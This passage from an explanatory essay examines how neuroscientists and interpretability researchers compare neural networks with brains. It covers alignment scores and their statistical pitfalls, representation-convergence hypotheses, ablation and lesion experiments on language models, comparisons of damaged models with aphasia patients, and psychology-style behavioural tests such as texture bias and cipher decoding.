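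The conditions were better than those possible in any laboratory. The activations had no noise, the correct design was among the candidates, and Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units from each layer. They estimate that a sample comparable to real single-neuron recordings would contain 1 to 200 units.

Regression identified the right design for most layers, but not for several layers in three of the networks. For instance, when ResNet18 stood in for the brain, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest. A neuroscientist relying on these scores would have concluded that the system has feedback connections, but ResNet18 has none.

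Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA. If *X* and *Y* contain the two systems' activations, with one row per stimulus and each unit's average subtracted, then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as making a table of similarities between stimuli for each system and checking whether the tables are proportional. In these tests CKA always gave the right design the highest score, though some wrong designs came close.

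Neuroscientists ask broad questions, such as whether the brain does something like attention, and don't expect a candidate to match the brain in every detail. Han and colleagues therefore removed the target networks' exact designs from the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. CKA showed no significant difference between the two families for 15 layers of the target networks, and regression showed none for 10. Even where the averages differed, the two families' scores usually overlapped, so the answer could depend on which few networks a researcher tested.

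The choice of pictures also affected the results. Han and colleagues measured how well a method separates designs by

(score of the right design − average score of the wrong ones) / (sum of the two)

so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.14. Photographs and rendered objects gave higher values than textures and noise, which are the images that Brain-Score used for the first two visual areas.

They also found that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, and the same was true of other networks. Predicting a network of the same design should give the maximum score, so if predicting monkey recordings gives a similar score, a higher regression score may no longer mean a more brain-like design.

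Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test with realistic noise, but with human choices in place of brain recordings. Their data came from an experiment in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. Let *S* be the similarity of two pictures in a network. The network's probability of choosing *a* from *a*, *b* and *c* is

exp(*S*_bc / *T*) / [exp(*S*_ab / *T*) + exp(*S*_ac / *T*) + exp(*S*_bc / *T*)]

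where *T* sets how random the choices are. If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, each has a similarity of 1 to a car, and *T* is 1, the network chooses the car 58% of the time.

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 image networks to 4.5 million human choices by applying a linear transformation to each network's activations. They adjusted a parameter, *T*, until each network's choices were as inconsistent as those of people, who agree with the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time. Then they replaced the human choices with one network's choices, refitted all 20 networks from scratch, and checked whether the network that had produced the choices predicted them best.

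With 100,000 trials it did so in less than half of the simulations, and even with 4.2 million trials in less than 80%. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the method does better than chance. But in a larger set of 30 networks, it correctly distinguished convolutional networks from transformers only 70.3% of the time, where chance is 50%.

The errors were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP often came out as the best match when another network had produced the simulated answers. Fitting the networks to human choices had made their similarity patterns more alike, and CLIP's was closer to the human pattern from the start. CLIP probably needed to change less to fit the simulated answers than the networks that had produced them, some of which had needed large changes before their patterns resembled the human one at all.

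Forbidding the transformation could avoid this, but the networks then predict people much less accurately. Avitan and Golan found that the more freedom a method has to adjust the networks, the better they predict and the harder they are to tell apart. In an extreme case of this problem, Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation can find any algorithm in any network.

Avitan and Golan warn that their figures don't apply to brain recordings, where each response consists of many continuous measurements rather than a single choice. But real comparisons are harder than both simulations in one respect, because the candidates never include the right answer, which is the brain itself.

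### What the language scores measure

Feghhi and colleagues examined what GPT2-XL predicts in the three datasets from 2021. In the main one, people read short passages while a scanner recorded their brain activity once after each sentence. Earlier studies had divided the sentences into training and test sets at random, so adjacent sentences from a passage could land in different sets. Scans taken close together in time are similar whatever the person is reading. A regression can therefore do well on the test if its inputs merely identify which passage each sentence comes from.

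To measure the effect of splitting the data randomly, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no information about language. The features were similar for nearby sentences in a passage and unrelated for sentences from different passages. With random splits, they predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL did, and accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When Feghhi and colleagues instead kept each passage whole, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers going from worst to best.

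They then asked how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success simple features could account for. Suppose GPT2-XL explains 4% of the variance, the simple features explain 3.5%, and both together explain 4.5%. GPT2-XL then adds 1 percentage point to what the simple features explain. That is a quarter of the 4 points it explains alone, so the simple features account for the other 75% of its success. The table shows the results as they added features one at a time.

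| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| + the usual meanings of its words | 81% | 90% |
| + the sense each word has in this sentence | 86% | 93% |
| + grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

In the main dataset, GPT2-XL with random weights explained almost no brain activity beyond what sentence length and position explained, which undermines the claim that the architecture is brain-like. In a second dataset, recorded from electrodes on the brain's surface, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the variance that the trained model explained. In the third, GPT2-XL did no better than chance. Even in the main dataset, it explained only 3 to 4% of the raw variance when no passage was split between training and test data.

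GPT2-XL and the brain may still have something in common. Word meanings are part of language, and the second row of the table agrees with what Fedorenko's students found when they altered sentences. But a list that gives each word a fixed vector also captures those meanings, without predicting the next word. The scores are therefore poor evidence that brains and language models process sentences in the same way. Feghhi and colleagues add that they didn't examine datasets with many hours of recordings per person, in which a language model's advantage over simple features might be much larger.

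The same group later extended the work to many more models, methods and datasets. In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) conclude that random splits contributed to influential but spurious findings. They also found that the way researchers extract activations can favour certain types of model. They acknowledge, however, that many studies avoid these mistakes, and *Open reviews* (2025), which includes an assessment of their work, likewise describes the errors as belonging to one line of papers.

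Some of the similarity survives stricter tests. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between language models and brain scans remain with fewer dimensions and new similarity measures, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. These results rule out some statistical artefacts but don't show which aspect of language is responsible, since any model trained on human text learns what words mean.

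*Back to the Feature* objects that a single score shows that there is alignment but not where it comes from, and proposes examining the separate dimensions of a model's activations. In the review *Linguistics and Human Brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) take alignment as evidence that language models capture dimensions relevant to human language, but they ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone claims a shared mechanism.

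### Prediction, control and explanation

A score may still be useful even if it can't identify a mechanism. Someone who builds a brain–computer interface, for example, needs accurate predictions and can ignore how the network produces them. Grujičić and Illari ask what similarity measures contribute to prediction, control and explanation, and focus on two studies that combined regression with an intervention.

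In 2019, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to control neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey visual system. They fitted an encoding model, then generated images that, according to the model, would drive a chosen neural site as strongly as possible. Many of these images looked like nothing in nature, yet they drove the sites more strongly than any ordinary picture had. In a second test, they tried to activate one site while keeping the others quiet.

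This is better evidence than a high score on more pictures of the usual kind, because the network had to correctly predict responses to images unlike those in its training. But the experiment tested only how pictures affect the neuron. Grujičić and Illari point out that it didn't trace what the neuron's activity contributes to recognising an object, and that activity above the normal range may not reflect how the brain usually works. An accurate map from images to responses is enough to control a neuron, even if the network computes that map differently from the brain.

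Sexton and Love (2022) worked in the opposite direction, from brain to network. They used a linear mapping to translate recorded brain activity into activations for a network layer, replaced the layer's own activations with these, and checked whether the network could still name the object. If it can, the brain activity must contain information that the rest of the network can use for the task. RSA and ordinary encoding models can't show this, because the variance that two systems share may be irrelevant to what they do.

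The two studies conflict on how network layers correspond to areas of the visual system. Bashivan and colleagues matched a middle layer to V4, which fits the usual order of layers and areas. Sexton and Love found that every area they tested, including the earliest, corresponded best to late layers, and they suggest that higher areas send information back to lower ones. Grujičić and Illari conclude that such research has made progress on prediction and control but hasn't explained object recognition. They trace the conflict partly to how engineers build the networks. Nobody decides in advance which layer should correspond to which area, so researchers rely on the similarity measure to match them.

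Sexton and Love's result could also be explained without feedback. An early visual area may contain information about an object's identity that a network can extract but the brain never uses. Baker, Lange and colleagues distinguish between usable and used information, and swapping brain activity into an artificial network tests only whether the information is usable by that network. Experiments that alter the network are also needed to test whether its own brain-like activity contributes to its performance.

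Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, set out three conditions a language model must meet to explain how people process language. It must take the same type of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and have an internal structure that corresponds meaningfully to the brain's mechanisms at a suitable level of abstraction. They argue that current models don't meet these conditions. But a model doesn't have to resemble a brain to show that something is possible. If it learns a grammatical pattern without any innate grammar, then innate grammar isn't strictly necessary for learning that pattern.

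*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) uses a more demanding measurement. In addition to the usual score, it checks whether a model's similarity varies across a set of visual regions in the same way a brain's does. Two models with the same score for one region can still differ in this pattern, so the comparison can distinguish models that the usual rankings can't.

### Whether capable systems converge on the same representations

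Different networks often resemble both one another and the brain, even when one learned from pictures and another from text. Some researchers conclude that all sufficiently capable systems converge on the same representations. The best-known version of this view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that models with enough capacity and data come to represent the world as it is and therefore end up alike. If this were true, it would greatly help interpretability researchers, because they could expect to find a representation from one system in all the others.

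*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that we can't see, but they don't see red. On this hypothesis, an animal's representations depend on its senses, goals, resources and surroundings, and a network's depend on its architecture, training data and objective. The more these constraints overlap between two systems, the more similar their representations should be.

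Both hypotheses allow for some shared representations. A bat, a rat and a person all need to represent solid obstacles, whether they detect them by echo, whisker or eye. If all good systems approach a single best representation, any differences between them should be error or noise, whereas under the Umwelt hypothesis many differences should be systematic and useful to the system that has them.

Bosch and colleagues cite examples from biology against convergence. The mantis shrimp has sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. People also differ from one another, for example in how they represent familiar and unfamiliar faces. A defender of convergence can answer that a shrimp doesn't have unlimited capacity and data. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more data still wouldn't acquire human representations,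 because it would still have a bee's body and needs. Their reply is plausible, but nobody can run the experiment that would test it.

Bosch and colleagues' evidence from artificial networks is more directly relevant to the dispute. Most conventionally trained image networks share the bias towards texture, which is surprising if each falls short of a single ideal in its own way. They also cite work in which better performance didn't necessarily bring better alignment with the brain, whereas under the Platonic hypothesis the two should rise together.

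Fedorenko and Eghbal Hosseini, a doctoral student in her lab, looked for sentences that different language models represent differently, and found that none of the models matched human brain recordings for them. On sentences where the models agreed with one another, they also matched the recordings. This seems to favour convergence, since it is what one would expect if agreement marked the correct representation and each model erred in its own way. But the models might also agree on these sentences because the demands on models and people overlap there. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether models with similar training depart from people in the same direction.

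The tests with known networks further weaken the case for convergence. Much of the evidence that different systems match the brain equally well comes from comparisons that use fitted weights to adjust each system before scoring it, and Avitan and Golan showed that this adjustment can hide differences between systems. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore come from the method. Measures without fitted weights avoid this problem, but one of them, CKA, also had trouble telling families of networks apart in Han and colleagues' tests.

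One weakness of the Umwelt hypothesis is that its list of constraints is long and open-ended, so researchers can explain almost any similarity or difference between systems after the fact by whether their constraints overlap. The hypothesis would be more convincing if researchers specified the constraints first and then correctly predicted which systems would align, and on what. Bosch and colleagues do propose using model comparison to map which constraints go with which similarities.

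The Umwelt hypothesis is the safer assumption when interpreting a language model. The model and its human readers both have to handle word meanings, so it is reasonable to draw hypotheses about the model from findings about how the brain represents those meanings. Findings about how the brain combines words with sight, movement or hunger are a much weaker guide to a model that has only processed text.

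## Experiments that damage or alter parts of a network

A brain-alignment score can show that some of a network's activity resembles a brain's, but not whether the network needs that activity. To find that out, researchers have to damage or change the network and see what it can still do. Neurologists have drawn conclusions from the effects of brain damage for more than 150 years, and their method has many of the same strengths and weaknesses in artificial networks.

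### The logic of lesions

Research on Wernicke's area, usually in the left temporal lobe, shows why recordings alone aren't enough to establish what a brain region does. People with damage there have trouble understanding speech and say wrong words, such as "foot" for "shoe". Live Science's *New study rewrites the role of a major speech hub* describes a November 2026 study of 28 people with electrodes on their brains. Some cells in the area fired about a quarter of a second before the person spoke. These cells might have been producing the speech, or their activity might only have accompanied it. The team therefore looked at hundreds of people who had surgery for tumours in the temporal lobe. Those whose operation damaged Wernicke's area were much more likely to have trouble speaking afterwards, which suggests that the area helps to produce speech.

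Removing almost any part of a network may do some harm, so removing a particular part is good evidence that an ability depends on it only if this does more harm than removing random parts. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports this comparison for the language model Llama-3. Removing the units identified as important for verbs changed the part-of-speech label in 46.3% of cases, while removing random units changed it in 4.5%. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%.

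The random units should match the chosen ones in number, and preferably in layer, because some layers are more sensitive to damage than others. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds another control by removing the units that were least active during the task. If this did as much harm as removing the most active units, strong activity would be a poor guide to importance.

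Even with good controls, we may not be able to tell from one lesion what a part is for. Suppose damage to part A stops a network from completing sentences but not from adding numbers. Part A might be specialised for language, or sentence completion might be more demanding. If both tasks drew on the same pool of 100 units, and sentences needed any 80 of them while sums needed any 40, losing 30 units would stop the sentences and spare the sums. No loss from this pool could stop the sums and spare the sentences, so if damage to part B does that, a shared pool cannot explain both results. Neurologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

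A double dissociation doesn't prove that A's function is language, though. Like the supposed Donkey Kong transistor, A may perform a small, general operation that only one of the two tests happens to require.

As with the microprocessor, a lesion with no apparent effect doesn't show that the part is useless. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that language models can keep their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after losing 40% of their layers. Their next-word predictions, however, get worse in proportion to the number of layers removed. Someone who used only MMLU might conclude that those layers did nothing.

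The method of removing a part also affects the result. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 5 and 6, and later layers have adapted to this. Setting it to zero removes the information it carried, but also gives the later layers a value they have never received, so any resulting errors may come from the unfamiliar value rather than the lost information. Fixing the activation at its average, say 5.5, removes the same information with less disturbance.

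### Do models depend on their most brain-like attention heads?

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested whether the attention heads that most resemble human brain activity are the ones a language model needs. Their human data came from an earlier experiment with 25 adults, five of whom left before finishing all five sessions. Participants saw seven icons arranged in a pattern and chose the missing eighth from four options. For example, AAABAAA continues with B. Some of the eight patterns were harder to see, such as ABCDEED, which continues with C.

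An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Each time someone's gaze landed on an icon, the researchers took the next 600 milliseconds of the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head. They averaged these stretches to get one waveform for each pattern. They could then use RSA to compare the similarities between the waveforms with those inside a model. Eight patterns make 28 pairs, so the human data in the comparison consist of 28 numbers.

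The models were 17 open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025. They received the patterns as words, after three solved examples of the same pattern. A model might have to complete "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" with "risk". The undamaged models chose the right word in 25% to 87.5% of the multiple-choice trials.

Pinier and colleagues gave every attention head three scores:

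- The brain score is high if the head's outputs treat the same pairs of patterns as alike as the EEG signals do.
- The patching score measures the head's effect on the answer. The researchers spoiled the pattern in a prompt by replacing some of its words, then gave one head its average output from intact prompts. If this raised the probability of the right answer from 10% to 14%, the head would score 0.04. Heads with the highest scores are called function-vector heads.
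- The concept score is high if the head's outputs are similar whenever the pattern is the same, whether the items are English words, German words or symbols, and whether or not the prompt lists options.

The brain score was almost unrelated to the patching score. Their rank correlation averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and was never higher than 0.077. The correlation between brain and concept scores averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33 across models. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

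Next, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero, starting with the highest-scoring heads and removing more and more. They compared the model's accuracy with its average accuracy across five ablations that removed the same number of random heads. For example, if accuracy fell to 30% with the chosen heads removed and to 50% with random heads removed, the loss beyond random would be 20 percentage points. The table shows the largest such loss for each ranking, averaged over the models.

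| Ranking used to remove heads | Largest loss beyond random | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score (function-vector heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level of guessing among four options. Removing brain-aligned heads from this model did about as much damage as removing random ones. In 15 of the 17 models, however, removing brain-aligned heads did more damage than removing random ones, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed.

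Function-vector heads unsurprisingly came first, since the researchers chose them for their effect on the answer to this task. Comparing the brain-aligned heads with the random ones is more informative. A head's resemblance to the EEG signal is only a weak indicator of its importance.

### Heads that look where people look

Of the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama-3.1-70B, nine attended mainly to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Pinier and colleagues call these novelty heads. Another seven, the repetition heads, attended more to repeated symbols. Similar groups appeared in most of the other models.

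The attention of novelty heads resembled human attention. In all 17 models, it correlated with the time people spent looking at each icon (0.37 on average). Yet removing heads in order of how well they fit the novelty profile usually did less harm than removing random heads. Llama-3.1-70B still chose correctly in 63.5% of trials without the 800 heads that fit the profile best, whereas removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%. On eight other tasks, including retrieving information from a text and continuing prose, removing novelty heads never did more harm than the random removals typically did.

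This attention pattern may be a by-product, since an attention head has to distribute its attention somewhere, even if the rest of the model hardly uses its output. The match with human gaze is also less specific than it seems. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the right answer, and most of the match came from those five. People may look at the B because it stands out or because they have worked out that it comes next.

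One control experiment makes me doubt that novelty heads are as dispensable as the main result suggests. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B, its accuracy fell by 5.5 points, from 70.5% to 65%. Removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers lowered it by 15 points. Removing the heads ranked highest for novelty may therefore do little harm partly because of the layers they are in. The random removals in the main experiment matched the number of heads but not their layers, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

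The experiment with the repetition heads also shows that a drop in accuracy may explain little about what the removed heads did. Removing them made the model less accurate, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads' outputs in every trial. The information about the pattern was still there, so the removed heads must have contributed in some other way.

The study covers eight patterns, one task and one kind of brain recording. The EEG signal reflects where people look and how hard they find a pattern, as well as how they reason about it. Recordings from other electrodes or a brain scanner might match different heads. The human data consist of only 28 numbers, averaged over people who contributed unequal amounts of data, so noise could hide a real relationship between brain scores and importance. Removing heads ranked by their similarity to a shuffled version of the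 human data would help show how much of the extra 12.8 points is due to similarity to the real data.

### Evidence that brain-like parts matter

Other experiments seem to support a closer connection between networks and brains. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localiser, a short test that typically compares activity while someone reads sentences with activity while they read strings of invented words. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to language models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* reports that removing the units selected by the localiser significantly impaired the models on language tasks. According to Pinier and colleagues, those units were also more brain-aligned than random units.

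Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, altered whole models instead of removing units. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, all released between 2018 and 2024, and brain scans from two datasets. In one, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book one word at a time, and in the other, six people read 11 stories from a radio show.

To make a model less brain-like, Merlin and Toneva attached a small component that learned to predict brain scans from the model's activations. Training would normally adjust the model to help this component, but they reversed the adjustment so that the scans became harder to predict. They also kept training the model to predict words in the text so that it wouldn't lose that ability.

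Training of this kind might damage a model whatever the scans contain. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained control models the same way, but shuffled the scans so that the scans no longer matched the text. They compared a model with its control only if the two predicted words about equally well and the model trained on correctly ordered scans was significantly worse at predicting brain activity. For BERT and the Harry Potter scans, six of the eight participants' models met these conditions. They checked brain alignment using scans from sections of the text left out of training, which avoids the problem Feghhi and colleagues found with random splits.

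The models trained to be less aligned with the brain did worse overall than the controls on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. The drop was largest for meaning and grammar. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama but just missed significance for GPT-2 with the Harry Potter scans (p = 0.055). With the radio stories, GPT-2's results were inconsistent, and the training had also reduced its brain alignment less. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the scans better, and these did better than the original models, especially on meaning and grammar.

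The paper concludes that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. I think this goes beyond the evidence. The tests used probes, so a lower score shows that a property such as a word's part of speech has become harder to read out of the activations, not that the model would use language worse. The models were also still about as good at predicting words.

The other problem is that the training may have removed information about word meanings. If that information helps to predict the scans, removing it is one way to make them unpredictable. A model without it will do worse on tests of meaning, whether or not its resemblance to a brain was useful in itself. Shuffled scans can't rule this out, because removing word meanings wouldn't make them harder to predict. A better control would remove a similar amount of linguistic information that doesn't help to predict the scans.

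### Why the results differ

Pinier and colleagues argue that their findings need not conflict with either of these studies, because the studies address different questions. This argument is fairly convincing for the localiser study, which selected units because they respond to language, not because they resemble a brain. Such units would matter more than random ones on language tasks. They would also better predict a reader's brain activity, even if that resemblance contributed nothing to the model's performance. Pinier and colleagues selected heads by their resemblance to the brain and then tested whether the model needed them.

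Merlin and Toneva removed information from a model's activations, whichever part of the model it came from, while Pinier and colleagues removed particular heads. Information can be important even when no single head is. If 50 heads all carry the meaning of a word, removing five may have no effect, but training the model to discard that meaning could make it perform much worse.

The recordings also differ. Reading a story involves understanding its words, so a model that predicts scans of readers probably contains some information about what the words mean. The EEG signals in the pattern task began each time a person's eyes landed on an icon, so they may resemble the activity of attention heads that respond to a striking symbol more than that of heads that predict what comes next.

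Differences in experimental design could explain the whole disagreement, but no one has yet shown which difference is responsible. One could rank a model's heads by how well they predict brain scans of people reading a text, remove the highest-ranked heads, and test how well the model handles the same text. If this did far more harm than removing other heads from the same layers, the weak result in the pattern task would probably be due to the task or the EEG signal. If it did little more harm, brain alignment would be a poor guide to which heads matter for language, too.

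### Comparing a damaged model with stroke survivors

Other researchers compare the errors of damaged networks with those of people with brain damage. Aphasia is a loss of language ability, often caused by a stroke. In a February 2026 preprint, Fridriksson and colleagues compared stroke survivors with LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, a model from early 2024 that processes pictures and text. They damaged the part that handles language, which has 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

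In each test they scrambled some of the weights in one layer. Every affected weight *w* became

*w*′ = *w*(1 + *ε*)

where *ε* is a random number with an average of zero. If *w* is 0.5 and *ε* is −0.3, the new weight is 0.35. The researchers varied the layer, the share of weights affected and the typical size of *ε*. In one of the more severe conditions, *ε* had a standard deviation of 1.9, which is enough to reverse the sign of about 30% of the affected weights.

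The researchers then gave the damaged model two clinical tests, one of picture naming and one that included sentence completion. They sorted its wrong answers into the same six categories they used for patients. These include errors of meaning (calling a horse a dog), errors of sound (saying "gat" for "cat"), unrelated words, and no response.

Of the 410 stroke survivors in the researchers' database, 214 had detailed enough records for the analysis of naming and 184 for sentence completion. The researchers trained a regression to estimate the damage in each of 24 brain regions from a patient's errors. On patients left out of the training, it explained at most 26% of the variation in a region's damage using naming errors and 21% using sentence completion errors.

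They then compared the model with the patients as follows:

1. Take the errors the language model made after a particular kind of damage, and use the regression to predict which brain regions would be damaged in a person who made them.
2. Find the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and average their actual brain damage.
3. Check whether the predicted damage correlates better with the damage in these five patients than with the damage in five patients chosen at random.

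It did so in 67.1% of 1,987 conditions for naming and 68.3% of 2,228 for sentence completion, compared with about half expected by chance. The average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. When the model made mostly errors of meaning, the regression predicted more damage to the ventral language pathway, which is associated with meaning. When it made more errors of sound, the prediction shifted towards the dorsal pathway, which is associated with speech sounds.

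The match can't provide much evidence about how language models are organised, although Fridriksson and colleagues take it as external evidence of this. The comparison uses only the language model's error rates. A program that knows no language and answers at random could happen to make 60% errors of meaning and 10% errors of sound. The regression would then predict the brain damage typical of patients with those error rates, and the five patients with the most similar errors would tend to have that damage. The program would match as well as a language model with the same error rates. The test mainly shows that the regression works for people. The two language pathways appear in the results because the regression learned from patients which errors go with which pathway.

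The damaged model made errors of meaning most often when the damage was to the middle layers, roughly the 8th to the 20th. Damage to the first five layers had less effect, and more severe damage led to more missing answers. Errors of sound were much rarer than in patients, which makes sense because a language model assembles its answers from tokens and doesn't plan the sounds of words. Missing answers could also have different causes in the model and in patients. A patient may try to find a word and fail, whereas severe damage may prevent the model from producing any sensible output.

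The journal *Patterns* published a study by the team in November 2026, according to Infosalus' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA* and 24matins' *Pourquoi des chercheurs « blessent » l'IA pour étudier son langage* (2026). Both articles describe the same basic experiment as the preprint, with damaged layers and clinical tests, but neither gives the numerical results. The figures above are from the preprint and may differ from the journal's. Infosalus reports Fridriksson's caution that the match is between patterns of failure, not actual structures.

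He also says that no earlier paper used these methods in this way. That may be true of the comparison with maps of brain damage, but earlier papers had already disrupted networks to imitate aphasia. *Predicting language treatment response in bilingual aphasia using neural network-based patient models* (2021) damaged small networks until their scores matched those of 13 bilingual patients. Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, disrupted parts of a large language model to imitate aphasia. Fridriksson also has a commercial interest in the method, as chief executive of ALLT.AI, which describes the method as patented in its press release *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026).

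The patients' data would allow a stronger test. Researchers could match a damaged model to patients by their naming errors alone, then use those patients' sentence-completion errors to predict the model's. The random program would fail this test unless its errors on the two tasks happened to be related as they are in people. If the predictions were accurate for damage to many layers, and more accurate than predictions based on the overall number of errors, this would be good evidence that language breaks down in similar ways in the model and in people.

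## Behavioural experiments borrowed from psychology

Fridriksson and colleagues compared damaged models with patients using only their wrong answers. Psychologists have mostly had to work like this, since they can't take a mind apart, and they have learned to design tests whose answers reveal something about the process behind them. A network's behaviour can rule out any procedure that would have produced different answers, though it doesn't show which part of the network does what.

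Research on hearing shows how behavioural experiments can guide the search for a mechanism. By the 1930s, experiments had established that people locate a sound partly by the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism for this, in which slow nerve fibres delay the signals and each cell's position in an array represents a particular time difference. Anatomists and physiologists then had something specific to look for. For artificial neural networks, He and colleagues recommend the same order of work, starting with behavioural experiments, then proposing a mechanism, then looking for it inside the network.

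### Controlled tests and ordinary behaviour

The hearing experiments belong to psychophysics, which uses simple, unnatural stimuli to vary as little as possible at a time. Ethology studies what animals do when nobody sets them a task. Ethologists have found, for example, that many species leave a patch of food once its calorie yield falls below average, which is the best time to leave.

Studying a large sample of a language model's ordinary use is the counterpart of observing an animal in its natural habitat. Researchers could find out which kinds of false statement users encounter most often and explain those first, instead of choosing behaviours that happen to interest them. But a network has no natural habitat, and a chatbot's everyday behaviour depends on who is using it.

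In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues ran the best-known psychophysical experiment on networks, which revealed a reliance on texture. They made pictures in which texture and shape disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. An answer of "cat" points to shape and "elephant" to texture. The networks tended to classify by texture, but they may also have computed the outline and given it less weight.

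Geirhos and colleagues used the result to design training that reduced the bias. According to He and colleagues, work from 2020 then suggested that the bias comes from the training data and not from the architecture. Although the original networks are now obsolete, Bosch and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most conventionally trained image networks share the bias. The main change has been in the explanation, which has shifted from the architecture to the training data.

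### Tinbergen's four questions

Niko Tinbergen, who helped to found ethology, pointed out in 1963 that "Why does the animal do that?" can mean four things. He and colleagues relay a version for machines. One example is a chatbot that can read rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". People in online forums use it to hide spoilers. The answers below are plausible illustrations that nobody has established for a particular model.

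| Question | What it asks about a machine | Possible answer for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What purpose does the behaviour serve? | It helps to predict text that follows a coded message, and it lets the chatbot help users who paste one in. |
| Origin | What incentives and history led to machines like this? | Companies found that training on vast amounts of Internet text gives useful general-purpose models, and coded messages came with the text. |
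| Mechanism | What happens inside the machine? | Some components may shift letters, or the model may have stored common words in coded form. |
| Development | How did this machine acquire the behaviour? | The ability grew as training supplied more examples, and an example in the prompt may improve it. |

Interpretability research mostly addresses mechanism, but other kinds of explanation, such as how a model learned a behaviour, can help researchers decide which mechanisms to look for. If a chatbot learned rot-13 from examples in forums, for instance, we should check whether it can decode rarer ciphers before we search its layers for a general decoder.

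Origin and development are harder to separate in a model than in an animal. He and colleagues count the training data as part of development, because training happens to one particular machine. But training also fixes a model's abilities before anyone uses it, much as evolution does for an animal. The most successful behavioural predictions so far are based on this comparison with evolution.

### Errors predicted from the training task

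Clark's nutcracker is a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and finds them months later. It does better in tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds. You could have predicted this difference from how the two birds live. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models, which are trained to predict the next word of Internet text.

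They predicted that models would do better at tasks that are common in that text than at equally simple but rare ones. They also predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and that the likelihood of the input would matter less. These predictions apply even to tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

The argument about likely answers uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the best output is the one that maximises

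P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a decoded sentence fits the coded message, and the second how likely the sentence is as text. Only one sentence fits exactly, so a perfect estimate of the first factor would identify it, but a network's estimate is seldom perfect. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to the right sentence and 0.1 to a wrong one that is 20 times as likely as text. If we set the right sentence's likelihood to 1, the products are 0.6 and 2, so the wrong sentence scores higher. McCoy and colleagues' analysis is at Marr's computational level, so they don't claim that a model carries out this multiplication.

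The experiments used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13% when the answer was a string of words like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

Task frequency mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages when each letter had been shifted one place in the alphabet and 76% when the shift was three, but 2% when it was two. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the Internet, and GPT-4 scored under 3% on all the others. Its wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 12, for example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

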